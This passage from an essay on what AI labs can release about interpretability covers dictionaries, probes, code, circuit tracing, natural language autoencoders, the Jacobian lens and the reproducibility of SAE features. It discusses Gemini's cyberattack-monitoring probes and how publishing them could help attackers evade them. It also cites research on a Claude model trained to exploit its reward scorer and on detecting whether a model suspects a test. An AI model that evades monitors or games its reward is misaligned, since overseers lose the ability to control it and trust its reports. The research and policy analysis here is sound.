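The dictionary would become more dangerous if the weights leaked. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary only has to be trained once, after which finding a relevant feature usually takes only a few well-chosen prompts. A thief with both files could skip the training. A small comparison in the paper's appendix gives some indication of how much this matters. The team took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect without the dictionary, using a direction computed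 from one or two example texts. The simpler directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. This choice of cases favours the dictionary, and the team says that simpler methods might catch up with more examples.

A published dictionary would probably save some work for a thief who had the model's weights. But the thief could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so most of the harm would come from the leak of the weights. The extra risk from releasing the dictionary depends on how likely a leak is and how much work the dictionary saves. A laboratory has to judge the chance of a leak over many years, because it cannot take a published file back.

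The misuse argument applies more directly to open-weight models, since anyone can immediately apply a published direction to them. Yet laboratories release dictionaries for open-weight models and withhold them for closed ones. They may reason that the open models are less capable, or that users can already retrain them, but in that case the main reason for withholding the closed dictionaries must be something other than immediate misuse. Anthropic also published labels for many sensitive features, including ones about making weapons and drugs. Templeton and colleagues left out the link to the example texts for one general feature about harm, but they said this was because the texts were unpleasant.

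### Probes that serve as monitors

Companies use some probes to help decide what customers can do with a model. A monitoring probe reads activations that the model already produces, so it takes very little extra computation. If the probe's score is above a threshold, the company can block the request or check it further. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini that the public uses.

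The best argument for letting outsiders test such a probe is that its accuracy depends heavily on the test. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs, trained on short prompts, failed to generalise to long ones, so a developer who had tested only short prompts would have overestimated the probe's accuracy. Outsiders might test other conditions that the developer missed. They also have an interest in false alarms, because harmful requests in this field closely resemble ordinary defensive security work. A security researcher whose legitimate requests keep triggering the monitor would want to know how often that happens to others.

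The argument against publication is that people trying to evade a monitor would learn what it detects and where it is weak. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence. One could conclude that publication would do little further damage, since determined attackers succeed without it, or that the monitor needs whatever protection secrecy offers, particularly against less skilled attackers. To decide between these views, a laboratory would have to measure how often attackers succeed with and without knowledge of the probe.

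This concern applies to the weights and thresholds of a deployed monitor and to detailed examples of what it misses. It is much weaker for a probe that researchers built to answer a scientific question and never deployed. It also does not seem to apply to probe designs in general, because Kramár and colleagues published theirs, including the formulas for each type of probe, the training procedure and the kinds of data used in testing. They present the work as a case study for other developers. They describe the layer as one "from the middle of the model", the same kind of partial detail that Anthropic gives.

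Even with the probe's weights, an outside tester could not compute scores without Gemini's activations. For a closed model, a tester therefore gains more from permission to submit prompts and see the monitor's scores than from the weights.

The distinction between research tools and monitors may not last. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, which accompanied its 2024 autoencoder study, that it hoped features could help monitor and steer models, and that it planned to test this on its frontier models. If a laboratory used some of a dictionary's features as monitors, the concern about evasion would extend to those features. It could still release the others if it could tell which ones mattered for monitoring.

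### Private and licensed text

A laboratory cannot show customer conversations or pages from licensed books in a public feature browser, even when they activate an interesting feature. This is a good reason to withhold some examples, but not to withhold the code or the dictionary's matrices, which contain directions rather than text.

Laboratories can also often use different text. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from Common Crawl and The Pile, two common research datasets, instead of Anthropic's internal training data. They left out books3, a collection of copyrighted books in The Pile. These datasets contain none of the human-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic tuned Claude, so the team warns that the examples may not clearly show what features for such dialogues do.

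Real usage data is harder to replace for monitors, because the developer needs to know how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work. Kramár and colleagues' harmless data included user traffic with personally identifying information removed. Removing names does not make a conversation safe to publish, since its topic may still identify the writer. Google can report the false-alarm rate without releasing that text, but readers then have to trust that the sample was representative. Incident investigations raise the same problem, because their evidence is the private record.

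### Code and staff time

Laboratories run their largest models across many processors, and the code for looking inside a model has to work with that system. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool that Anthropic built for this and, at the time, used for essentially all of its interpretability work. The tool starts a server that holds the model, and researchers connect to it from a notebook to read or change activations. It had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on other internal software. Elhage and colleagues describe it as "very tied to the particular details of our model code and our infrastructure". They published its design rather than its code, and invited other laboratories to contact them.

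The code behind the 2024 Claude 3 Sonnet study was more elaborate. The contributor notes list software for managing interdependent jobs on a computing cluster, splitting the autoencoder across several processors, and shuffling a very large set of stored activations, and most of this software would not run outside Anthropic.

Code that does not run can still be useful to read. A second team could see how the original researchers filtered examples, normalised activations or handled special tokens, which a paper may describe loosely or leave out. Dependence on internal systems explains why Anthropic did not release a working package, but it is a weaker explanation for withholding the code that computes a score or a graph. That code might contain layer names or array shapes that reveal the architecture. In that case, the real reason for withholding it is to keep the architecture secret, and Anthropic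 could remove those details before release.

Laboratories can release at least some of their interpretability code without releasing the proprietary models they studied. In May 2025, two months after the Claude 3.5 Haiku paper, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for producing attribution graphs on popular open-weight models. OpenAI had already released training code with its GPT-4 study.

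Separating the code takes time. In the statements discussed here, no laboratory gives staff time as a reason for withholding anything, but there are signs that it matters. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the 2025 release together with an outside group, Decode Research. Even an internal clean-up of the Claude 3 Sonnet code involved ten people, according to the contributor notes. Writing documentation and answering questions also take researchers away from new experiments, which is a serious drawback for a team that considers its research urgent.

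The work of preparing and supporting a release is mainly a reason to withhold software that others are supposed to run. Uploading a finished dictionary or a table of results takes much less work, though a security or legal review could add to it. A laboratory could also release untidy code with a warning that it offers no support.

### Open weights and the case for scrutiny

The wider dispute over openness concerns the models themselves. In July 2026, dozens of technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which developers anywhere can study, modify and improve. Signing did not commit them to release the weights of their own leading models, and Google and OpenAI keep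 theirs closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter with a statement of the company's position. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He is concerned about powerful models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. Developers have great difficulty adding safeguards to open weights or monitoring their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.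 He thinks testing should settle such questions before release.

The statement does not discuss interpretability tools, and its reasoning only partly applies to them. Like model weights, a dictionary cannot be withdrawn once released. But it has no capabilities of its own, because it cannot produce text. If Anthropic applied Amodei's standard to dictionaries, it would test what an attacker could gain from one, with and without the model's weights, and use the results to decide whether to release it.

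Critics see commercial motives behind the laboratories' caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say safety rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to keep competitors out. Researchers and start-ups also argue that science depends on broad access to AI. These claims are about model weights and do not establish why any laboratory withheld a particular dictionary.

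Secrecy can shield interpretability claims from scrutiny even when the company does not intend it to. When a company chooses which features and graphs to publish, it also chooses which evidence its critics can examine. An honest team can unknowingly pick unusually clear examples or make a coding error that changes a result. Outsiders might find such problems if they could rerun the analysis, but they cannot do so when the company withholds the materials, even for a good security reason.

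### Casper's criticism and the replies

In *EIS XIII*, the AI safety researcher Casper (2024) criticised the Claude 3 Sonnet study on the day Anthropic published it. Sixteen days earlier, he had made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve, each with a probability. He judged that the paper had fulfilled three. The probabilities summed to 3.74, so the paper fell modestly short of his expectations. It scored −0.74 under his rule, which subtracts the sum of the probabilities from the number of successes. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments", and his stronger objections were to the kind of evidence it presented.

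Casper wrote that Anthropic had presented selected examples and demonstrations without showing that sparse autoencoders did better than other methods at a practical task. One person objected that steering the model was practical. Casper answered that a proper test would mean choosing a list of changes in advance, trying to make them with the autoencoder, and comparing the results with those of other techniques. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because a dictionary must first be trained, which takes a lot of computing power.

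Anthropic could have run those comparisons without releasing anything, and outsiders could not have run them on Claude 3 Sonnet with the dictionary alone. Casper's post does not ask for the dictionary's release.

Casper also objected that the paper made overly general claims and neglected earlier work on how interpretability methods can mislead. He noted that peer review would normally reduce such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in it. He worried that Anthropic's publicity encouraged people to think researchers had solved interpretability, and raised the possibility of "safety washing", meaning the use of safety research to improve a company's reputation. As an example, he pointed to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. A commenter traced the claim to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and argued that the firm was to blame,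 since Anthropic's researchers had clearly described how much remained to be done. Casper accepted this as basically fair, but still thought that sweeping statements in the paper contributed to the misunderstanding.

Another reply defended Anthropic's choice of experiments on the grounds that finding out whether sparse autoencoders work on a very large model was important in itself, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but "can't run the scaling experiment". This is a good reason for Anthropic to do the scaling work first. It also makes outside scrutiny more valuable, because nobody else could repeat that work.

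One commenter used the public feature browser to check a feature labelled as being about AI causing harm or becoming uncontrollable. They found passages that were clearly on that subject but activated the feature only weakly, and concluded that it might be hard to choose a threshold for using such features to detect malicious behaviour. They admitted to picking their example. They could not measure how common the problem was because the browser did not let them see the feature's activation on a large set of texts that they had labelled themselves.

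## What can be released when the model cannot?

A laboratory that keeps its model's weights private can still publish its method and let others apply it to open-weight models through a companion release, which is code or trained tools for those models published alongside a study of the closed one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 small in 2024. Anthropic has since supported larger companion releases for circuit tracing (May 2025), natural language autoencoders (May 2026) and the Jacobian lens (July 2026).

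### Circuit tracing

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku rely on a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The MLP is the part of each layer that processes the information at each position. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP, whereas each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the approximated MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

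*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that computes attribution graphs for open-weight models. By default, the library traces at most 7,500 features and up to ten candidate next tokens, or fewer tokens if those cover 95% of the probability.

A graph of that size is unreadable, so the library prunes it. It keeps the fewest nodes that together account for at least 80% of the influence, then the fewest edges that account for at least 98%. Anyone comparing two graphs needs to know these thresholds, since a weak path may be missing from one graph only because researchers pruned that graph more heavily.

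The tracing, pruning and display steps are general. Researchers have to train new transcoders for each model, label their features again, and compute a new graph for each prompt. The library starts from trained transcoders, so it works only on models for which someone has already published them. At launch, Anthropic had used it on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs relied on transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. The list later grew:

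| Open-weight model | Sizes | Available transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer, and cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |

The cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 are the closest to what Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic's had about 30 million features. A computation that spans several layers can appear as a chain of similar features in a per-layer transcoder, where a cross-layer transcoder might use only one. A graph for Gemma 3 may therefore look different from a graph for Claude even if both models solve the problem the same way.

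People can use the method without installing anything. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), Lin describes the version on Neuronpedia, where visitors enter a prompt for Gemma 2 2B and get a graph within seconds. Visitors made almost 5,000 graphs in about two weeks. Neuronpedia also published a file format, based on Anthropic's, and a validator that finds missing fields, so people can upload graphs made with other software. The site displays Anthropic's finished Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs in the same interface.

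The library also lets researchers set a feature to any value and see how the output changes, which is how Anthropic tested its own graphs. For Gemma 2 2B, this runs on Google Colab's free processors. Hanna and colleagues include a tutorial that uses open-weight models to repeat findings from the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, so newcomers can compare their first results with a worked example.

### Natural language autoencoders

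*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to describe activations in text. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, researchers have to label the features before they can describe an activation. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

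Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of it. The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2\right]}$$

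where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder's error was 0.2, the score would be 0.75.

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring each rebuilt activation closer to the original. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. For the open-weight versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions.

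This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. The team therefore first trains both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. It also uses a penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The reconstruction score is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and the paper's finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

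The descriptions still contain fabricated details. For a prompt containing one line of a couplet about a carrot, the description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Deleting a false claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction less than deleting a true one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them with another method.

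The training procedure is general, and Chalnev independently developed a very similar one. Both networks must be retrained for each new model, and the choice of layer matters. The team tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the resulting habits, but not the motive.

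Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the release of the training code and trained versions for "several open models". The *NLA Models* collection by kitft, Fraser-Taliente's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains four pairs:

| Open-weight model | Layer | Verbalizer | Reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8B parameters | 5B parameters |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 12B | 8B |
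| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 27B | 19B |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 71B | 47B |

The reconstructors are smaller because they keep only the layers up to the one under study. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors try the two largest pairs in a browser. Since each model has a pair for only one layer, users can't check whether a finding would change at an earlier layer without training their own pair. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, so the trained pairs save other researchers a lot of money.

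The paper also prints the prompts for the summaries, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card for the Qwen verbalizer, names the verbalizer's two public training datasets, WildChat (conversations) and Ultra-FineWeb (web pages). It reports a score of 0.752, measured on the training set, so the score on unfamiliar text may be lower. Half of the reinforcement learning data for the open-weight versions was conversations, while about 95% of the text for the Claude versions resembled ordinary pretraining data. If the Gemma and Claude autoencoders describe similar activations differently, the cause could be this difference in training rather than a difference between the models.

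Anthropic has a much stronger reason to withhold the Claude verbalizers than to withhold a dictionary, because a verbalizer is a complete, retrained copy of the model. Publishing one would release a modified version of Claude's weights, which someone could probably retrain into a useful general model.

*Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* reports that a verbalizer for Gemma 3 could describe feature directions from Qwen2.5 after a linear map translated them into Gemma's activation space. An outsider who wanted to use an open-weight verbalizer on Claude in this way would still need Claude's activations to fit the map.

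### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no second network, only the matrix $\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}} / \partial \mathbf{h}_\ell]$ for each layer, which estimates the average effect of a small change to an activation on the model's final activation. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and pass the result through the model's own output step:

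$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}_U\, \text{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell\, \mathbf{h}_\ell)\right)$$

The norm step rescales the vector, $\mathbf{W}_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to 1.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: "spider", "legs" and "the". Two prompts give the following matrices, followed by their average:

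$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{J}_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2 in the lower left of $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ means that a small increase in the activation's first number raises the second number of the final activation by twice as much. The readout for $\mathbf{h}_\ell = (3, 1)$ then takes three steps:

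1. Multiply by the matrix: $\mathbf{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell = (0 \times 3 + 1 \times 1,\; 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1) = (1, 7)$.
2. Rescale so that the squares of the numbers average 1. Here that means dividing by 5, which gives $(0.2, 1.4)$.
3. Compare the result with each token's row in $\mathbf{W}_U$. If the rows are $(0, 2)$ for "spider", $(1, 1)$ for "legs" and $(2, 0)$ for "the", the scores are 2.8, 1.6 and 0.4.

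"Spider" comes first, with a probability of about 72% after softmax. The logit lens, which omits $\mathbf{J}_\ell$, would rescale $(3, 1)$ directly and put "the" first and "spider" last. *J-Space* (2026) shows a similar difference in Gemma 3 4B on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first on the Jacobian lens's list at layers 22 to 24, before any word for spider appeared near the top of the logit lens's list.

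Researchers can also use the same matrix to intervene on the activation. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{J}_\ell$ is a direction for one token, in this example $(4, 2)$ for "spider" and $(0, 2)$ for "the". The activation $(3, 1)$ equals 0.75 times the first plus −0.25 times the second. Swapping these two coefficients changes the activation to $(-1, 1)$, and the lens now ranks "the" first and "spider" last. In a real model, the swap does not change any part of the activation that the two directions do not cover. Researchers then continue running the model to see whether its answer changes too.

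Anthropic's code, *jacobian-lens*, computes the matrices for open-weight models, applies them, and draws the same kind of interactive page as the paper's. It comes with a tutorial notebook and two collections of prompts, one for repeating the experiments and one for evaluating lenses. Anthropic wrote the prompts specially, so they contain no customer text. The release does not include model weights or the text used to compute the averages.

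The code specifies details that the formula leaves ambiguous. The average is over pairs of positions. Each pair combines the position where the activation changes with the same or a later position where researchers measure the effect. In a three-token text, the first position starts three pairs, the second starts two and the last starts one. Someone reading the formula might average the pairs for each starting position and then average the three results, which would give the last position's single pair as much weight as the first position's three pairs together. According to its documentation, Anthropic's code adds up the effects for each starting position before averaging, so all six pairs have equal weight. The documentation also specifies 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and says that about 100 sequences are enough for a usable lens.

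Anthropic describes the code as "not maintained and not accepting contributions". Its *headvis*, a tool for examining attention heads, has a similar notice, and Anthropic does not promise to fix even security problems. Publishing code on these terms takes a laboratory little work, and an unchanging version has some value as a record of the method. But the software it depends on will change, and Bai and colleagues found that broken software environments often stop interpretability code from running. The licence allows others to keep their own versions working. Circuit-tracer, by contrast, is still maintained.

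The formula, code and prompts can be applied to other models, but the matrices are specific to one model and may need to be recomputed after further training. The matrix files are small compared with a dictionary. If activations have 8,192 numbers, $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ has about 67 million entries per layer, while the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would have roughly 550 billion parameters at that width, as estimated earlier.

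Neuronpedia has done this computation for many open-weight models. Four days after the paper, Lin and Chanin reported in *Welcome to the J-Space* (2026) that the site offered precomputed lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and that visitors could use 12 of the models in a browser. According to the download page, *jacobian lens*, the lenses were computed with Anthropic's code, so researchers can download one instead of computing the average themselves, or compute their own and compare the two.

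### Prompts, settings and results

A companion release provides tools for other models. A laboratory can also publish many details of the original experiments on its closed model, because those details don't include the model's weights.

Prompts are the most obvious example. With the exact wording, outsiders can test another model, look for cues the researchers missed, and check whether the closed model still behaves as reported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues printed a prompt that asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward. In their tests, the model almost always gave an even number, but they reported that the result did not seem to replicate on the public API and that the answers changed with the size of the reward. Readers therefore know that the autoencoder was used to explain a fragile behaviour.

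That experiment depended on sampling settings as well as wording. For interventions, the important settings are the layer, the token positions and the strength. Publishing them lets outsiders check whether an effect appears only under carefully chosen conditions. *J-Space* reports that, in one set of tests on Claude, replacing one concept with another through the Jacobian lens produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and that doubling the strength raised this to 101.

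A laboratory can publish intervention strengths without revealing the scale of its model's activations by expressing each strength relative to the activation's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this, so a strength of 0.5 means a change half as long as the activation. A setting from one model may still need adjustment on another. Lin and Chanin found it easy to push smaller models too far, and got the desired result by intervening at fewer layers.

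If a laboratory releases its labelling rubric, outsiders can apply it to their own results or dispute it. If it also releases the result for each example, they can check how the laboratory applied the rubric. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to decide whether descriptions of Claude's activations showed that the model suspected a test. They published the grader's instructions and reported 97% agreement with human judgements on 186 descriptions. But they graded 50 descriptions from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one mentioned a test, so a single grading error could change whether a transcript was counted.

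Small error rates can matter a lot under that rule. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions, and the errors were independent, it would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. It actually flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, so its false-alarm rate on such text must be much lower. With the 186 individual judgements, anyone could check whether the disagreements were mostly false alarms or missed cases, even without access to Claude.

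Random seeds fix the choices that software makes by chance, such as the order of training data or the words a model samples. The verbalizer samples its words, so two runs can describe the same activation differently. A second team using the released Gemma version could use the original seeds to check whether a difference came from chance or a coding mistake, though small numerical differences between processors can still change the result. Outsiders cannot rerun experiments on a closed model, even with the seeds, but a table of results from several seeds would show them how much the findings vary.

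Negative results help readers judge how often a method works and help other researchers decide what to try. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activation. This worked about half the time. When they replaced the activation outright with the rebuilt one, Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. For the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, the prompts on which the method gave little insight would be especially useful to release, because outsiders could run them on Gemma and see whether the method fails there too.

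A laboratory can also publish tests for people who write their own version of the code. For the Jacobian lens, one test replaces $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the output should match the logit lens exactly. Another test changes an activation slightly, reruns the model, and compares the actual effect with the effect the gradients predict. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports passing both, with no difference on the first and a relative error below one in a million on the second. Passing these tests makes a simple coding mistake a less likely explanation for the failed replication.

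A laboratory could also release a known result for others to check their work against, such as the finished lens for one open-weight model. The project *olmo-3-7b-jlens* plans to check its lenses against Neuronpedia's method in this way before publishing new ones for later training stages of the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B.

### What an open-weight model cannot settle

All of these tests could succeed even if a result about Claude were wrong. Anthropic's internal code has to run on its own systems and may differ from the public version. An error that exists only in the internal code would not affect anyone's results on Gemma or Qwen, so outsiders would have no reason to suspect it.

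A companion release also cannot show whether Claude has a particular feature, whether a published graph is typical of the ones Anthropic made, or whether an activation reading explains why Claude misbehaved in a specific incident. If a mechanism reported for Claude does not show up in open-weight models, the models may differ, or the open-weight tools may be worse. For instance, the NLAs had different training data, and the open-weight transcoders are much smaller than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

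A laboratory could make these explanations easier to tell apart by running its public code on both an open-weight model and its own, with the same prompts and settings, and publishing the results for every example. Outsiders could rerun the open-weight experiments and find mistakes in them. They would still have to trust the laboratory's results for the closed model, but they would know which code and prompts it claims to have used.

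## Would a second team get the same dictionary?

A laboratory that withholds a dictionary can still publish the recipe for it: the loss function, the number of features, the sparsity setting and a description of the training text. Anthropic published much of this for Claude 3 Sonnet. In experiments on open-weight models, however, two dictionaries made from the same recipe often differ in a large share of their features. If the recipe always led to the same features, anyone with permission to read the model's activations could rebuild the withheld dictionary with little more than computing time.

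### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from matrices of random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss. The loss is non-convex, meaning it has many separate low points where small adjustments no longer help. A random seed determines the starting numbers and so influences which low point training reaches.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much this matters by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. The features come out in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across dictionaries using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.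 Suppose feature A1 in one dictionary has a similarity of 0.95 to B1 and 0.90 to B2 in the other, while A2 has 0.92 to B1 and 0.50 to B2. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.45. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.82.

They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

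Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest available match in the other run was active on fragments of longer words. A second team could therefore miss an interpretable feature without making a mistake.

The 30% figure does not transfer directly to Claude 3 Sonnet. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 256 times as many features as the Llama ones. But Anthropic used the older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on feature strength. Paulo and Belrose found it more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. Longer training also increased the overlap.

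Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, selected the settings that gave the most consistent results, and reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features. This average differs from the share of features above a threshold, because it could mean that every pair scores 0.80, or that four-fifths of pairs score 0.95 and the rest 0.20. Paulo and Belrose reported that the older design was more consistent than TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues found the reverse, and one likely reason is that many features in their older-style dictionaries were hardly ever active, which lowered the average.

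Publishing the seed would help only a team that also had the same code, the same model and the same text in the same order.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and text

A recipe also involves choices that have no single correct answer, and each of them changes which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied one such choice, the number of features, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

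Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature and need only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second description, although it contains no new information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It used an average of four directions per feature and explained 55% of the variance in the original decoder directions, so the breakdown is only partial.

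Song and colleagues used synthetic data with known features to show why runs disagree when the dictionary's size doesn't match the number of true features. With 160 slots for 80 true features, the dictionaries recovered the true features well (an average similarity of 0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because several learned directions could stand for the same true feature. With only 80 slots for 800 true features, agreement between runs fell to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so researchers can't choose a dictionary size to match.

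The sparsity setting also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that if the setting produces the wrong number of active features, the autoencoder learns incorrect features. In its toy models, when two true features tended to occur together, the autoencoder mixed part of one into the direction for the other.

The amount of training text affects which features a dictionary learns more than it affects the usual measures of quality. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the large run's from early on. But under the strict matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used, the small runs of one design shared only 2%, 17% and 29% of their features with the large one. A team that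 checked only reconstruction would think it had rebuilt the dictionary when it had recovered few of the features. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same starting values. If so, a team using a new seed might get even less overlap.

They also prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge as the data grows, provided that the training problem has only one best set of features and training finds it. The seed experiments give reason to doubt both conditions.

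The choice of training text also affects the dictionary, though this effect is harder to isolate. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared Pythia 70M dictionaries that were trained on different web corpora and found both similarities and differences. In one comparison, the amount of text, the length of the passages and the sparsity also differed, so the corpus may not fully explain the results. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes that features become unreliable when the text is unlike anything the model learned to handle, and trains dictionaries on text generated by the model itself. The laboratory behind a closed model may keep its corpus private, in which case a second team would have to use a different one.

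### Which features come back

An overlap of 30% or 42% could mean that every feature has a moderate chance of returning, or that some nearly always return and others almost never do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by training 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions did not have to match.

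Most features were near one of the extremes. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. The shares depend on the design of the autoencoder:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
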